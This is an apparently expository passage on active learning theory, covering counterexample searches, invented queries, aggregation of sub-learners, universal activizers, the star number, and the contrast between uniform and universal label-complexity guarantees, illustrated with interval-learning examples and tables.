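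For single intervals, if the expert's first search finds a positive, the learner needs to consider only the intervals that contain it, and θ falls from the order of 1/ε to at most 4. If the expert reports that there are no positives, that report proves that the all-negative classifier is perfect. In that case, one search replaces 99 labels for ε = 0.01.

SEARCH also solves the problem of certifying a single interval when the target might have more. Wherever the remaining classifiers all agree, they must be right, since SEARCH would have returned any example they all got wrong as a counterexample. They can err only where they disagree, and CAL has already made those errors rare enough. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that for a target with k intervals, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches. The number of labels grows like a power of k times a power of log(1/ε).

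This result depends heavily on the expert's report that no counterexample exists. An expert can show the learner a positive, but may miss a rare one and find nothing. To be sure that none exists, the expert would have to know the target well or examine all the data, and would then be doing the work that SEARCH saves the learner. The method is most realistic as a way to find the first positive.

### Inventing the examples

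CAL chooses from examples that occur in the data. A learner may save more labels if it can make up examples and ask for their labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that this helps for some concept classes but not others. They study the realizable case and require a guarantee that holds for every data distribution.

For straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side, a learner that can invent examples needs only O(log(1/ε)) labels. This is an exponential improvement over a learner restricted to a pool of existing examples, which needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case.

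For example, when the data lie on a circle, a learner that can label only points on the circle has to check about 1/ε separate arcs to certify that there are no positives. A learner that can also label points off the circle can request labels at the four corners of the smallest square that encloses it. If all four are negative, every point inside the square is negative, because the negative side of a line contains every point between any two of its points. Four labels therefore certify the whole circle, whatever the value of ε. If some corners are positive and others negative, binary search along the edges of the square finds the two places where the line crosses them.

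Wang and Dughmi extend this idea to any distribution of points in the plane. They choose a central point and a pair of axes so that each quarter of the plane contains a fixed fraction of the data. A constant number of invented examples then determines the labels of a constant fraction of the points. Repeating this on the remaining points gives the logarithmic bound.

Inventing examples does not help in the same way with intervals. Although every point between two positive examples must be positive, the points between two negative examples can have either label. The lower bound for certifying the all-negative classifier still applies, because it holds even when the learner can request the label of any point on the line.

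For learners restricted to a pool, a quantity called the star number determines which classes allow exponential savings in the worst case. It does not do so for learners that can invent examples, since lines in a plane have an infinite star number. Wang and Dughmi tried replacing it with the number of invented examples needed to confirm a proposed labelling of the data, but this also fails. In a class they construct, two labels are always enough to confirm the correct labelling, but any learner needs a number of labels that grows like a power of 1/ε to find it.

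The deciding property may be whether a constant number of invented examples can always halve the set of possible labellings. This property has been shown to be sufficient for exponential savings and is conjectured to be necessary for infinite classes.

In practice, an expert may not be able to label an invented example. When Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang used this approach to train a network on handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images their algorithm produced contained no recognizable character.

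## How does a learner collect savings it cannot confirm?

For single intervals, an all-negative default answer handles the one target that is hard to certify. Richer classes have many such targets, so one default is not enough. Balcan and colleagues replace it with a list of guesses about the kind of target the learner faces. They run a separate learner for each guess, then use a few more labels to choose among the resulting classifiers. A few are enough because choosing a classifier doesn't require measuring its accuracy.

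### The aggregation procedure

The procedure starts with the concept class divided into a finite or infinite sequence of subclasses, each with its own sub-learner. Sub-learner i assumes that the target belongs to subclass i, and it should need few labels when this is true. For unions of at most two intervals, the subclasses could be the empty interval, exactly one interval and exactly two intervals. CAL can serve as the sub-learner for each.

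With a budget of t labels and an allowed chance of failure δ, the procedure has four steps.

1. Find the largest k for which k² times 72·ln(4k/δ), rounded up, is at most t/2. Only the first k sub-learners take part.
2. Give sub-learner i a budget of t/(4i²) labels, and let it return a classifier.
3. For each pair of classifiers, go through fresh unlabelled examples until there are 72·ln(4k/δ) on which the two differ. Request the labels of those examples and count each classifier's mistakes.
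4. Return the classifier whose worst count, over all its comparisons, is the smallest.

With t = 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, k is 3. The three sub-learners get 2,500, 625 and 277 labels, and each comparison uses 395. The sub-learners' budgets shrink as 1/i², so they add up to less than half of t however many sub-learners take part. Each sub-learner joins when t is large enough, and its share of t then stays fixed as t grows.

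Suppose the target is the interval from 0.62 to 0.72. The sub-learner for the empty interval returns the all-negative classifier, and the one for single intervals finds the target almost exactly. The target has no second interval, but suppose the sub-learner for two intervals returns the correct interval plus a false one, 0.002 wide, in a stretch where it has no labels. The comparisons then give roughly these numbers of mistakes out of 395.

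| Classifier | Against no positives | Against one interval | Against two intervals | Worst count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No positives | – | 395 | 387 | 395 |
| One interval | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Two intervals | 8 | 395 | – | 395 |

The procedure returns the single interval. The false interval covers only 0.2% of the line, but it is the only place where the last two classifiers differ, so all 395 labels fall inside it. Finding 395 examples there takes about 200,000 unlabelled examples, which the theory does not count.

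### Comparing is cheaper than certifying

When two classifiers differ on an example, exactly one of them is right, so the better one is wrong on at most half of the examples where they differ. The constant 72 makes a sample large enough to show this reliably. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from its true value, implies that the observed share of mistakes exceeds the true share by more than 1/12 with probability at most δ/(4k).

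So the best of the k classifiers is almost certainly wrong on at most 7/12 of the examples in each of its comparisons. The classifier the procedure returns has a worst count at least as low. Against the best one, its true share of mistakes is then at most 7/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, so it is wrong at most twice as often as the best one where they differ. Everywhere else they make the same mistakes, so the returned classifier has at most twice the error rate of the best.

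The error rate ε does not appear in this argument. A comparison takes 395 labels whether the two classifiers differ on a tenth of all examples or on a millionth, although the learner has to search through far more unlabelled examples in the second case.

Labels requested only where the candidates disagree cannot certify a classifier's error rate, because it can also make mistakes where they all agree. If the target in the example above also had a second interval from 0.9 to 0.901, and every sub-learner had missed it, all three classifiers would classify that stretch as negative, so no comparison would request a label there. The single interval would still win with the same counts, although its error rate would be 0.1%. To rule this out, the learner would need labels throughout the region where the classifiers agree.

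Balcan and colleagues turn this into a bound on the true label complexity. Let Sᵢ(ε, δ, h) be the number of labels that sub-learner i needs for a target h in subclass i. The whole procedure then needs at most the larger of

4i²·Sᵢ(ε/2, δ/2, h) and 2i²·72·ln(4i/δ),

with Sᵢ and 72·ln(4i/δ) rounded up. If the target belongs to several subclasses, the one that gives the smallest result counts. The 4i² offsets the sub-learner's small share of the budget. It aims for ε/2 because the comparisons can double the error rate. The other quantity is the budget at which sub-learner i joins, and it does not depend on ε.

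For a fixed target, i is a constant, so not knowing which subclass contains the target increases the number of labels by only a constant factor. The number of labels grows with 1/ε at the same rate as if the learner had known the subclass.

That constant can be large. In an extreme case, each subclass contains a single classifier, so the sub-learners need no labels. Balcan and colleagues use this to show that in any countable class, such as the intervals whose endpoints are fractions, finitely many labels are enough to reach zero error with probability 1 − δ. But if the target is the thousandth classifier on the list and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 1.6 billion labels. A passive learner of intervals with that many labels would already have an error rate of a few billionths.

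### Intervals, trees and linear separators

Balcan and colleagues apply the procedure to unions of at most k intervals, for any fixed k and any data distribution. They divide the class into subclasses by the number of intervals a target needs. If the target needs exactly two, every other classifier in its subclass also has exactly two, so no classifier close to the target can have an extra thin interval. Within its subclass, the target's disagreement coefficient θ is at most proportional to k + 1/w, where w is the probability of its smallest positive or negative stretch. This bound is finite, although θ may be unbounded in the full class. CAL therefore needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels in each subclass, and so does the aggregation procedure for the whole class.

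The table applies the bound to the interval from 0.62 to 0.72, when the class allows up to two intervals and the examples are evenly spread. The target is in the second subclass, so i is 2. That subclass's sub-learner uses the two-phase search.

| Error rate aimed at (ε) | Labels the sub-learner needs | Bound for the whole procedure | Labels to certify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 | 2,928 | about 100 |
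| 0.0001 | 66 | 2,928 | about 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 78 | 2,928 | about 1,000,000 |

The bound stays at 2,928 labels because at these error rates it depends on the comparisons, not the search. At ε = 0.01 it is far above the 473 random labels a passive learner needs, so aggregation guarantees no saving. At ε = 0.0001 the passive learner needs about 47,400, so aggregation does guarantee one. A learner designed for intervals can do better by returning the simplest classifier that fits its labels. Aggregation is useful because it also covers classes for which nobody has designed such a rule.

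For example, Balcan and colleagues apply it to decision trees that split on one feature at a time, with data distributed uniformly over a cube. They put no limit on the number of leaves, so the full class has infinite VC dimension. If each subclass contains only trees with a given number of leaves, each target has a finite θ in its own subclass, and the number of labels again grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

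Linear separators need just two subclasses when the data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in n dimensions. One subclass contains the separators that give every example the same label, so a single label identifies the target. The other contains the rest. Within it, θ is at most a constant times √n/λ, where λ is the probability of the target's rarer label.

This bound comes from a limit on how far a nearby separator can shift or tilt. Let α be the angle between the directions two boundaries face, and let λ and λ′ be the probabilities of their rarer labels. Balcan and colleagues show that the two separators disagree on a fraction of examples that is at least |λ − λ′| and at least (2α/π)·min(λ, λ′). A separator within distance r of the target must then have a λ′ within r of λ, and can tilt only by an angle of order r/λ. Shifting the boundary this far affects examples with a total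 probability of at most 2r. Tilting it affects a band around the boundary with width of order r/λ, which in n dimensions has a probability of order √n·r/λ. Dividing by r gives a bound of order √n/λ.

A separator through the centre has λ = 1/2, so θ is of order √n, as in the previous section. If the separator cuts off a cap with probability 0.001, the bound is 500 times larger, but it still does not depend on ε. CAL therefore needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels for every target in this subclass. After aggregation, the same holds for every linear separator, including the targets with λ = 0 that take Ω(1/ε) labels to certify.

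As with θ, a roughly even spread of data is enough. If the probabilities are within a factor of two of uniform, the learner can discard unlabelled examples at random until the rest look uniform, then run the same algorithm with half the target error rate.

### Where the certificate is lost

In these examples, each sub-learner can certify its own result if the target belongs to its subclass. Balcan and colleagues prove that a class can always be divided into such subclasses when the savings are exponential. Suppose some algorithm learns every target in a class with a true label complexity of at most γ times a power of log(1/(εδ)), where γ and the power depend on the target. Then the class can be divided into subclasses in which a power of log(1/(εδ)) is also enough for verifiable learning.

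The proof puts a target in subclass i if both its γ and its power are at most i. A learner that knows i can calculate how many labels any target in the subclass could require. It can therefore convert its budget of t labels into an error bound,

ε̂ = (2/δ)·exp(−(t/i)^(1/i)),

without examining the labels at all. To make sure that its answer is in the subclass, it runs the original algorithm and returns the nearest member.

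When the savings are exponential, the only information the learner lacks for a certificate is a valid upper limit on i. Each sub-learner's error rate is guaranteed to be at most ε̂ if the target is in its subclass, but the comparisons select a good classifier without establishing that this condition holds. An overseer who knew from another source that the target had exactly one interval could use the corresponding sub-learner's bound directly.

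The proof doesn't give a practical way to find the subclasses, because it defines them using an algorithm that already works. Sorting targets by how many labels they take to certify often fails too. Among unions of at most two intervals, the targets that are hard to certify are the single intervals and the empty set. Grouping these into one subclass still leaves the empty set hard to certify, because the subclass also contains thin intervals that differ from it only slightly.

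Balcan and colleagues instead suggest repeating the split. The first round starts with the whole class and keeps the targets for which θ is infinite. Each later round recalculates θ using only the remaining targets and again keeps those for which it is infinite. For unions of at most two intervals, this removes the targets with two intervals first, then those with one, leaving the empty target. The method works for all of their geometric examples, but it does not always produce a good division.

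### Beating any passive learner

The general theorem of Balcan and colleagues covers every class of finite VC dimension, including those for which exponential savings are impossible. For any fixed data distribution and any passive learner with label complexity Sₚ(ε, δ, h), there is an active learner whose label complexity is o(Sₚ(ε/4, δ, h)) for every target h on which Sₚ grows without limit as ε shrinks. If Sₚ stops growing, the passive learner reaches zero error after a finite number of labels, and no learner can improve on that rate of growth. The same argument works with any number above 1 in place of 4.

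Since some passive learner always needs only O(1/ε) labels, the o(1/ε) result follows.

The proof uses the boundary of a classifier, which is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of the region where the classifiers within distance r of it disagree. In the class of single intervals, the boundary of an interval of positive width is its two endpoints, which have probability zero. The boundary of the empty interval is the whole line, for the same reason that its θ is unbounded.

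Suppose first that every classifier in the class has a boundary of probability zero. The learner uses a third of its labels on random examples, which leaves a version space whose diameter is at most of order (d·ln t)/t when δ is fixed. The remaining classifiers are all close to the target, so they disagree only on a small region around its boundary, and the probability of that region shrinks to zero as t grows.

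The learner then goes through a longer run of new examples. Like CAL, it requests labels only in the region of disagreement, but it also keeps the other examples and gives each the label that the remaining classifiers agree on. All the labels are correct, and the run can contain many more examples than the learner requests labels for. With a threshold on evenly spread data and δ = 0.05, a budget of 3,000 labels typically produces about 8,200 labelled examples, and a budget of 30,000 produces about 820,000.

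The passive learner trains separately on three of the four quarters of this enlarged set, so the probability that all three attempts fail is at most δ³. The active learner also takes any classifier from the version space that fits the last quarter, in case the passive learner is a poor one. It then uses its remaining labels to compare the four classifiers as before.

Many classes contain targets whose boundaries have positive probability, so the next step divides the class. It sets aside the classifiers whose boundaries have probability zero, sorts the rest into groups with boundaries of nearly equal probability, and repeats this within each group. A classifier has fewer neighbours in a smaller group, so its boundary can shrink.

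The VC dimension d limits this process to d rounds of splitting. If a classifier still had a boundary of positive probability after d + 1 rounds, each round would give a point that nearby classifiers could label either way. The boundaries in a group have nearly the same probability, so those of nearby classifiers overlap, and the label chosen at one point would not restrict the labels at the others. The class could then label d + 1 points in every way, which contradicts the definition of d. The division therefore produces a countable list of subclasses, and the aggregation procedure combines their learners.

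Balcan and colleagues note that when every boundary has probability zero to begin with, active learning also reduces the number of labels needed for verifiable learning to o(1/ε). That condition holds for every class of VC dimension 1, for example. The learner loses its certificate only when it has to divide the class and doesn't know which part contains the target.

### Universal activizers

The theorem provides a learner built for a given distribution. That learner has to sort classifiers by the exact probability of their boundaries, including whether it is zero, which no finite number of unlabelled examples can determine. Hanneke notes that estimating the probabilities from data would not be enough to fix the method. *Activized Learning* therefore introduces a different algorithm that works for every distribution without requiring the distribution as input.

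Hanneke calls the algorithm a universal activizer. An activizer takes a passive learner and a label budget, chooses which labels to request, and trains the passive learner on the result. If the passive learner has label complexity Λₚ, the activized version must have a label complexity Λₐ that satisfies

Λₐ(cε, f, P) = o(Λₚ(ε, f, P))

for some constant c ≥ 1, for every target f in the class and every distribution P, apart from trivial cases. The activizer is universal if it does this for every passive learner. Hanneke proves that a universal activizer exists for every class of finite VC dimension.

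The definition excludes two kinds of case as trivial. In the first, the passive learner already needs at most a power of log(1/ε) labels, perhaps because its default classifier happens to be the target. The activized learner must then stay within a power of log(1/ε) too, but it does not have to improve on the passive learner. In the second, the passive learner never reaches some error rate, however many labels it receives. Hanneke points out that aggregation with a reliable learner can remove this restriction.

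Requesting labels only where the version space disagrees is not enough for a universal activizer. Hanneke analyzes a simple version of this approach that uses half its labels on random examples and the rest on the region of disagreement. It succeeds for every passive learner if and only if every target has a boundary of probability zero under every distribution. The empty interval violates this condition because its boundary is the whole line. For that target, the learner requests nearly every label, so its training set is no larger than a passive learner's.

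### Inferring a label from an assumption

Suppose a learner of intervals has labels for 100 random examples, all negative. It picks an unlabelled example at 0.4 and temporarily assumes it is positive. The version space still contains thin intervals around 0.4 that fit this assumption. None can extend past the nearest negative example on either side, so they all classify an example at 0.8 as negative. The learner records 0.8 as negative without requesting its label.

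If the target has no positives, the assumption about 0.4 is false, but the conclusion about 0.8 is still correct. Intervals around 0.4 can be thin enough to be arbitrarily close to the empty target. When all the classifiers that fit the assumption agree on a label, they include these very accurate intervals, so the label can be wrong only on a set of examples with probability zero.

The general method uses several such points. A version space shatters a set of points if it can still label them in every possible way. The learner takes a set S that the version space shatters and adds a new example x. If the version space shatters the larger set too, S provides no information about x. If it doesn't, some labelling of S forces the label of x, and the learner can infer that label.

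One choice of S might be misleading. In the interval example, an assumed positive very close to x may have no negative example between it and x, so it does not determine the label of x. The algorithm therefore tries many sets of the same size. It requests the label of x only if the version space still shatters at least half of these sets after x is added to each. Otherwise it infers the label that most of the sets support.

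The right size of S depends on the unknown target. For a union of intervals, each point in S uses up one spare interval. Suppose the class allows two intervals and the target has one. If S is a single point outside the target's interval, making it positive uses the second interval. If the point is inside, making it negative splits the target's interval in two. Either way, no spare interval is left, so any other example must keep its true label if labelled examples separate it from the point in S and from the target's endpoints. If the target is empty, both intervals are spare, so S needs two points.

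### The three stages on intervals

Hanneke's algorithm divides its budget of t labels into three equal parts.

1. It requests the labels of t/3 random examples and finds the version space.
2. For each k from 1 to d + 1, it uses sets S of k − 1 points to build a training set. First it estimates from unlabelled examples the probability Δ that a new example will need a label request. It then goes through t/(6·2^k·Δ) new examples, requesting some labels and inferring the rest.
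3. It trains the passive learner on each of the d + 1 training sets. It compares the resulting classifiers on examples where they differ and returns one with an error rate at most about twice that of the best.

The number of examples in stage 2 keeps the label requests within budget. Round k makes about t/(6·2^k) requests, so all the rounds together make about t/6, half of what the budget allows. The learner needs no round beyond k = d + 1, since the class cannot shatter d + 1 points.

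For single intervals, d is 2, so there are three rounds. This example uses a budget of 300 labels and evenly spread data, and assumes for simplicity that the learner knows Δ exactly.

If the target is the interval from 0.62 to 0.72, the 100 labels in stage 1 include about ten positives. The remaining classifiers disagree only in the two gaps around the endpoints, which have a total probability of about 4%. When k is 1, S is empty and the algorithm requests labels only in those gaps. It processes about 630 examples with about 25 label requests, and every label in the training set is correct. With a budget of 3,000 labels, it would process about 63,000 examples with about 250 requests.

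In the round with k = 3, the learner requests no labels for this target. It infers labels as if each endpoint lay in the middle of its gap, so some of them may be wrong. If these errors make the resulting classifier much worse, the comparisons in stage 3 protect the learner from it.

If the target has no positives, all 100 labels in stage 1 are negative. With k = 1, the region of disagreement is the whole line and Δ is 1, so the algorithm processes only 25 examples and requests every label. With k = 2, it checks whether the version space can make both a new example x and a random point positive. This is possible only if no negative example lies between them, which is true for about 2% of random points. The other 98% support a negative label for x, so the algorithm correctly infers that every new example is negative. Since Δ is zero, only the precision of the algorithm's estimate of Δ limits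 the size of the training set.

These inferences can also be wrong. Suppose the target is an interval of width 0.005. The 100 labels in stage 1 miss it with probability about 61%, and if they do, the round with k = 2 labels examples inside it as negative. The 25 requests in the round with k = 1 would usually miss it as well. If the passive learner returns the all-negative classifier from every training set, the candidates never differ, so stage 3 has nothing to compare. The algorithm then returns a classifier with an error rate of 0.5% without detecting the mistake.

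With a budget of 3,000, stage 1 has 1,000 labels and misses this interval less than 1% of the time. For any fixed interval, the chance of missing it goes to zero as the budget grows, which is all the definition of label complexity requires. But for any budget there are thinner intervals that the learner would probably miss, so it cannot use its inferred labels as a certificate.

Like CAL, the method depends on correct labels. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) uses a different algorithm for noisy labels.

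If a classifier that fits a given set of labels can be found quickly, the computing time for the first two stages grows only polynomially with d·t. The time for the comparisons is harder to bound, because two classifiers may differ so rarely that the learner has to search an enormous number of unlabelled examples to find one where they disagree. Hanneke shows that stopping the search early preserves the o(1/ε) result, but leaves open whether an efficient universal activizer always exists.

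*Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the shattering method to partial concept classes, whose classifiers can be undefined on some examples. The method combines a growing number of these classes. Running a separate learner for each would use too many labels, so the algorithm runs one learner and averages the shattering probabilities across the classes before deciding whether to request a label. It can achieve an expected error rate of o(1/t) after t labels, even for some classes of infinite VC dimension.

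## Why do worst-case bounds show no savings?

Hanneke's activizer eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning for every target interval, yet the usual worst-case bound for intervals is of order 1/ε for both active and passive learners. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite this bound for any learner that can only request labels. The bound counts the labels needed to be accurate, so the extra labels needed to verify accuracy don't explain it. Both results are correct because the worst-case bound requires a single constant to cover every target, while Hanneke's result lets the constant depend on the target.

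### One constant for all targets, or one for each

Let P stand for a learning problem, meaning a target together with a data distribution. Let t be the label budget and R a rate of decrease, such as R(t) = 1/t or R(t) = e^(−t). Both kinds of guarantee bound the expected error rate after t labels by C·R(c·t), for every t. Hanneke and colleagues show that they differ only in the order of two phrases:

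- Uniform: there are constants C and c such that, for every P, the bound holds (∃ C, c ∀ P).
- Universal: for every P, there are constants C and c such that the bound holds (∀ P ∃ C, c).

In a uniform guarantee the constants come first, so they can't depend on the problem. In a universal guarantee they can.

One interval learner uses half its label budget on evenly spaced points. If any of them is positive, it uses the other half to search for the interval's two endpoints. Otherwise it returns the all-negative classifier. The table gives its error rate for each interval width, with the interval in the worst possible place.

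| Budget | Width 0.1 | Width 0.01 | Width 0.001 | Width 0.0001 | Worst width for this budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| 100 | under 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | under 10⁻⁶ | under 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | under 10⁻⁶ | under 10⁻⁶ | under 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

For an interval of width w, the error rate stays at w until the label budget t reaches about 2/w, then drops sharply. The last column uses a thinner interval for each larger budget, so its error rate falls only like 2/t. The error rate therefore falls exponentially in t for every fixed interval, but only like 1/t in the worst case.

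With C = 1, an error bound of the form e^(−ct) must hold through the long flat stretch before the learner finds a positive, so c can be at most about 0.0035 for an interval of width 0.001 and about 0.0005 for width 0.0001. This limit approaches zero as the intervals get thinner, so no positive c works for all of them.

A better search could not substantially improve the last column, as a variant of the earlier slot argument for certificates shows. Suppose there are 2t equal slots and the target is positive on one of them, chosen at random. A learner with t labels can check at most half the slots. If it finds no positive, it has to guess, and no single classifier can have an error rate below 1/(2t) for two different slots. Its chance of getting below 1/(2t) is therefore at most (t + 1)/(2t), just over half. With 1,000 labels, there is some interval of width 0.0005 for which the learner's error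 rate is at least 0.0005 almost half the time. With 10,000 labels, the learner could easily find that interval, but a narrower one would cause the same problem.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* describes a uniform bound as the upper envelope of all the learning curves, and criticizes it for letting the worst case change with the sample size. A real project has the same source of data no matter how many labels it collects. To observe the uniform rate in an experiment, a researcher would have to measure learning curves on many problems and keep only the highest error rate for each number of labels. The paper also cites experiments from the early 1990s in which error rates fell much faster than uniform bounds predict.

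### The star number

Dasgupta's star, which has a spoke for each thin interval, explains why intervals have a linear worst case. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) extends this idea to any concept class with a measure called the star number.

The star number of a class is the largest s for which some classifier h₀ in the class and some set of s points have the following property. For each of the points, the class contains another classifier that disagrees with h₀ there and agrees with it at the other s − 1 points. If such sets exist for every s, the star number is infinite. When h₀ is the target, a learner has to check the labels of all s points to rule out all of these other classifiers.

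The star number of thresholds is 2. With one point on each side of a threshold, moving the threshold can change either point's label without changing the other's. With three points, at least two are on the same side, and any move that changes the label of the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

For intervals, h₀ can be the all-negative classifier. A thin interval around any one of the chosen points gives a classifier that disagrees with h₀ on that point and no other chosen point. This works for any number of points, so the star number is infinite. The circle example shows that the star number is also infinite for linear separators (halfspaces) in two or more dimensions.

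A minimum width makes the star number of intervals finite. For intervals of width at least w on a line of length 1, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. It is about 2/w instead of 1/w because the rival intervals can overlap, as long as each contains only one of the points.

A class can have many features and still have a modest star number. A decision stump compares a single feature with a threshold, and *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) proves that stumps on k features have a star number of exactly 2k. Each feature adds two to the star number, the same as a single threshold.

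| Concept class | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals of width at least 0.1 | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| Intervals of width at least 0.001 | 2 | 2,000 to 2,002 |
| All intervals | 2 | infinite |
| Linear separators in the plane | 3 | infinite |

The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension d, but as intervals show, it can be infinite when d is 2.

Hanneke and Yang's main result for the realizable case bounds the number of labels that the best active learner needs for the worst target and distribution. If the class is infinite, ε is below 1/9 and δ is below 1/3, this number is at least a constant times the largest of

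min(s, 1/ε), d and log(1/ε),

and at most a constant times

min(s, d/ε)·log(1/ε).

If s is finite, the worst-case number of labels grows only like log(1/ε) once ε is small enough. If s is infinite, that number is at least of order 1/ε, as in passive learning.

The lower bound comes from applying the slot argument to the wheel. The worst distribution spreads the data evenly over about 1/ε points on the rim, or over all s points if s is smaller than that. The learner has to check a constant fraction of these points.

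Hanneke and Yang prove that the star number equals the maximum of the disagreement coefficient θ over all targets and distributions. This helps with the upper bound, because a finite star number limits θ for every problem. CAL therefore never has to request labels from a region much larger than the remaining error.

Worst-case bounds also allow for the worst data distribution, so they make some classes look harder than they are on ordinary data. When data are spread evenly over a sphere, separators through its centre have a small θ, and CAL certifies them with few labels. But in three dimensions, if all the data lie on a small circle on the sphere, such a separator can cut off any single point. The class therefore has an infinite star number, even though that distribution may never occur in practice.

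### Why the two label counts merge

A uniform guarantee also removes the difference between the number of labels needed to learn an accurate classifier and the number needed to prove that it is accurate. Balcan and colleagues note that "the entire distinction between verifiable and true sample complexities collapses" if the bounds cannot depend on the unknown target and distribution.

To see why, suppose a learner's true label complexity is at most S(ε, δ) for every target and distribution. Anyone who knows S can turn it into a certificate:

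1. Take the budget t and find the smallest ε for which S(ε, δ) is at most t.
2. Report this ε as the error bound ε̂.
3. Run the learner and return its classifier.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε̂, because S covers whichever target is the true one. The bound is available before the learner requests any labels. For thresholds on evenly spread data, a budget of seven labels guarantees an error rate of at most 1/128, wherever the switch is.

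The same procedure works for intervals, but the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose a learner requests labels for t evenly spaced points and places each endpoint midway between the nearest positive and negative points, returning the all-negative classifier if it finds no positives. Its error rate is at most 1/(t + 1) for every interval, so 99 labels are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in advance. Certifying the all-negative classifier took the same number of labels.

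In a worst-case bound, the true label complexity rises to match the verifiable one, which stays the same. When there are no positives, for example, the true label complexity is zero if the constant may depend on the target, and about 1/ε if it may not. It rises because the learner must be equally prepared for every thin interval it might have missed.

Dependence on the target makes the two counts differ only when it involves a property the learner cannot observe, such as whether there is a second interval.

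### Setting a budget for an interval of unknown width

The main objection to universal guarantees is practical. Someone who pays for labels usually has to decide how many to buy, and a saving that begins at an unknown point doesn't help them decide.

Suppose the interval has width 0.001. At ε = 0.001, active learning saves no labels because the all-negative default is already accurate enough. For smaller ε, the two-phase learner needs 2,995 random labels for a 95% chance of finding a positive, plus a few dozen for the binary searches. At ε = 0.0005 the total is 3,019, about a third of the 9,500 random labels that a passive learner needs. At ε = 0.00001 the total is 3,031, less than a hundredth of the roughly 474,000 that a passive learner needs.

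Those savings are large, but planning for them requires knowing the width. The next table keeps ε at 0.00001 and varies the width. The passive learner needs about 474,000 labels in every row.

| Width of the interval | Labels the active learner needs | Share of the passive total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 335 | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | 3,031 | 0.6% |
| 0.0001 | 29,992 | 6% |
| 0.00002 | about 150,000 | 32% |

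Sixty-five labels are enough for the first row but almost useless for the last. To cover every width above ε, this learner would need about 300,000 labels. That is still fewer than passive learning needs, but the saving is no longer exponential. Evenly spaced labels would reduce the number to about 100,000, the order of magnitude expected from the star number.

A few thousand negative labels can't rule out a small positive interval. If 3,000 random labels are all negative, an interval of width 0.001 is unlikely, since it would produce this result only 5% of the time, but an interval of width 0.0001 would produce it 74% of the time. The person paying for labels has to decide whether to continue without knowing whether finding the first positive will take another hundred labels or another hundred thousand.

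Beygelzimer and colleagues write that rare classes are common in practice, and that finding one example of a rare class can use up the entire labelling budget. When that happens, the project ends on the flat part of its learning curve, before an exponential rate has had any effect.

The objection is weaker if the label budget can change during learning. When the target is a single interval, a learner that requests labels one at a time can tell when it has found a positive, and from then on it can closely predict how many more labels it needs. The total is unpredictable at the start because the interval's width is unknown, but the learner can recognize the saving when it occurs. If the target might have a second interval, the learner gets no such signal.

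A little outside knowledge can also remove the problem. Suppose an expert can promise that the interval is at least 0.001 wide. The learner then needs only 1,000 evenly spaced labels to be certain of finding a positive, and another 16 to locate both endpoints to within a total error of 0.00001. This total of 1,016 labels is fixed in advance and always suffices. The promise makes the star number finite and turns a universal guarantee into a uniform one. It has to come from outside because negative labels alone cannot establish a minimum width.

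### Guarantees for choosing an algorithm

Hanneke responds by using label complexity only to compare algorithms. An algorithm that needs fewer labels than another for every target and distribution is the better choice, other things being equal, even if no one can detect the improvement in a particular application.

Hanneke compares this role to that of universal consistency, which statisticians have long used to judge methods. An algorithm is universally consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible value for every distribution. This property doesn't give a sufficient sample size, because for any algorithm and any rate of convergence, however slow, some distribution keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. Still, failure to converge even with unlimited data is a reason to be wary of a method.

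The two interval learners support the reply. The first spaces all its labels evenly, and the second saves half for binary search. With 1,000 labels, their worst-case error rates are about 0.001 and 0.002, so the first is better under a uniform analysis. But on an interval of width 0.1, the first learner's error rate can be as high as 0.0009, while the second's is far below one in a million. Most people would want the second learner, and only the universal analysis gives a reason to choose it.

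*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke, 2026) makes a similar case for passive learning. Any application involves a single distribution, so a uniform bound may be too pessimistic. A theory of universal rates can still identify the best rate for a class and which algorithms achieve it.

But the theorems establish less than the reply requires. Hanneke's rule applies when one algorithm is better than another for every target at every error rate. An o(1/ε) result shows only that an algorithm is better once the error rate is small enough, and how small depends on the target. With the same 1,000 labels, the binary-search learner can miss an interval of width 0.0015 that falls between its 500 evenly spaced labels, which leaves an error rate of 0.0015. The learner that spaces all 1,000 labels evenly is sure to find the interval, and its error rate is at most 0.001. Neither learner is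 better on every target with 1,000 labels, so choosing between them requires a judgment about which widths are likely.

In extreme cases, a universal guarantee holds even though no label budget gives any assurance about the error rate. *A Theory of Universal Learning* describes a class in which the examples come in groups of one, two, three and so on. Each classifier is positive only within a single group, where it can follow any pattern. For any fixed problem, a passive learner's error rate falls exponentially, because after one positive label it has only finitely many patterns left to consider. But if the data are spread over a group of a million examples with random labels, a learner with 1,000 labels has to guess nearly all the others, and its error rate is close to 50%. For any budget, there is a group large enough to keep the error rate this high.

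*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions scored by squared error. For one countable class, the worst-case excess error is 1/4 at every sample size, no better than always predicting 1/2. Yet on each fixed problem in that class, the excess error falls nearly exponentially as the sample grows. Knowing the universal rate of such a class doesn't help someone with 1,000 labels, and it may be a poor guide even for choosing an algorithm.

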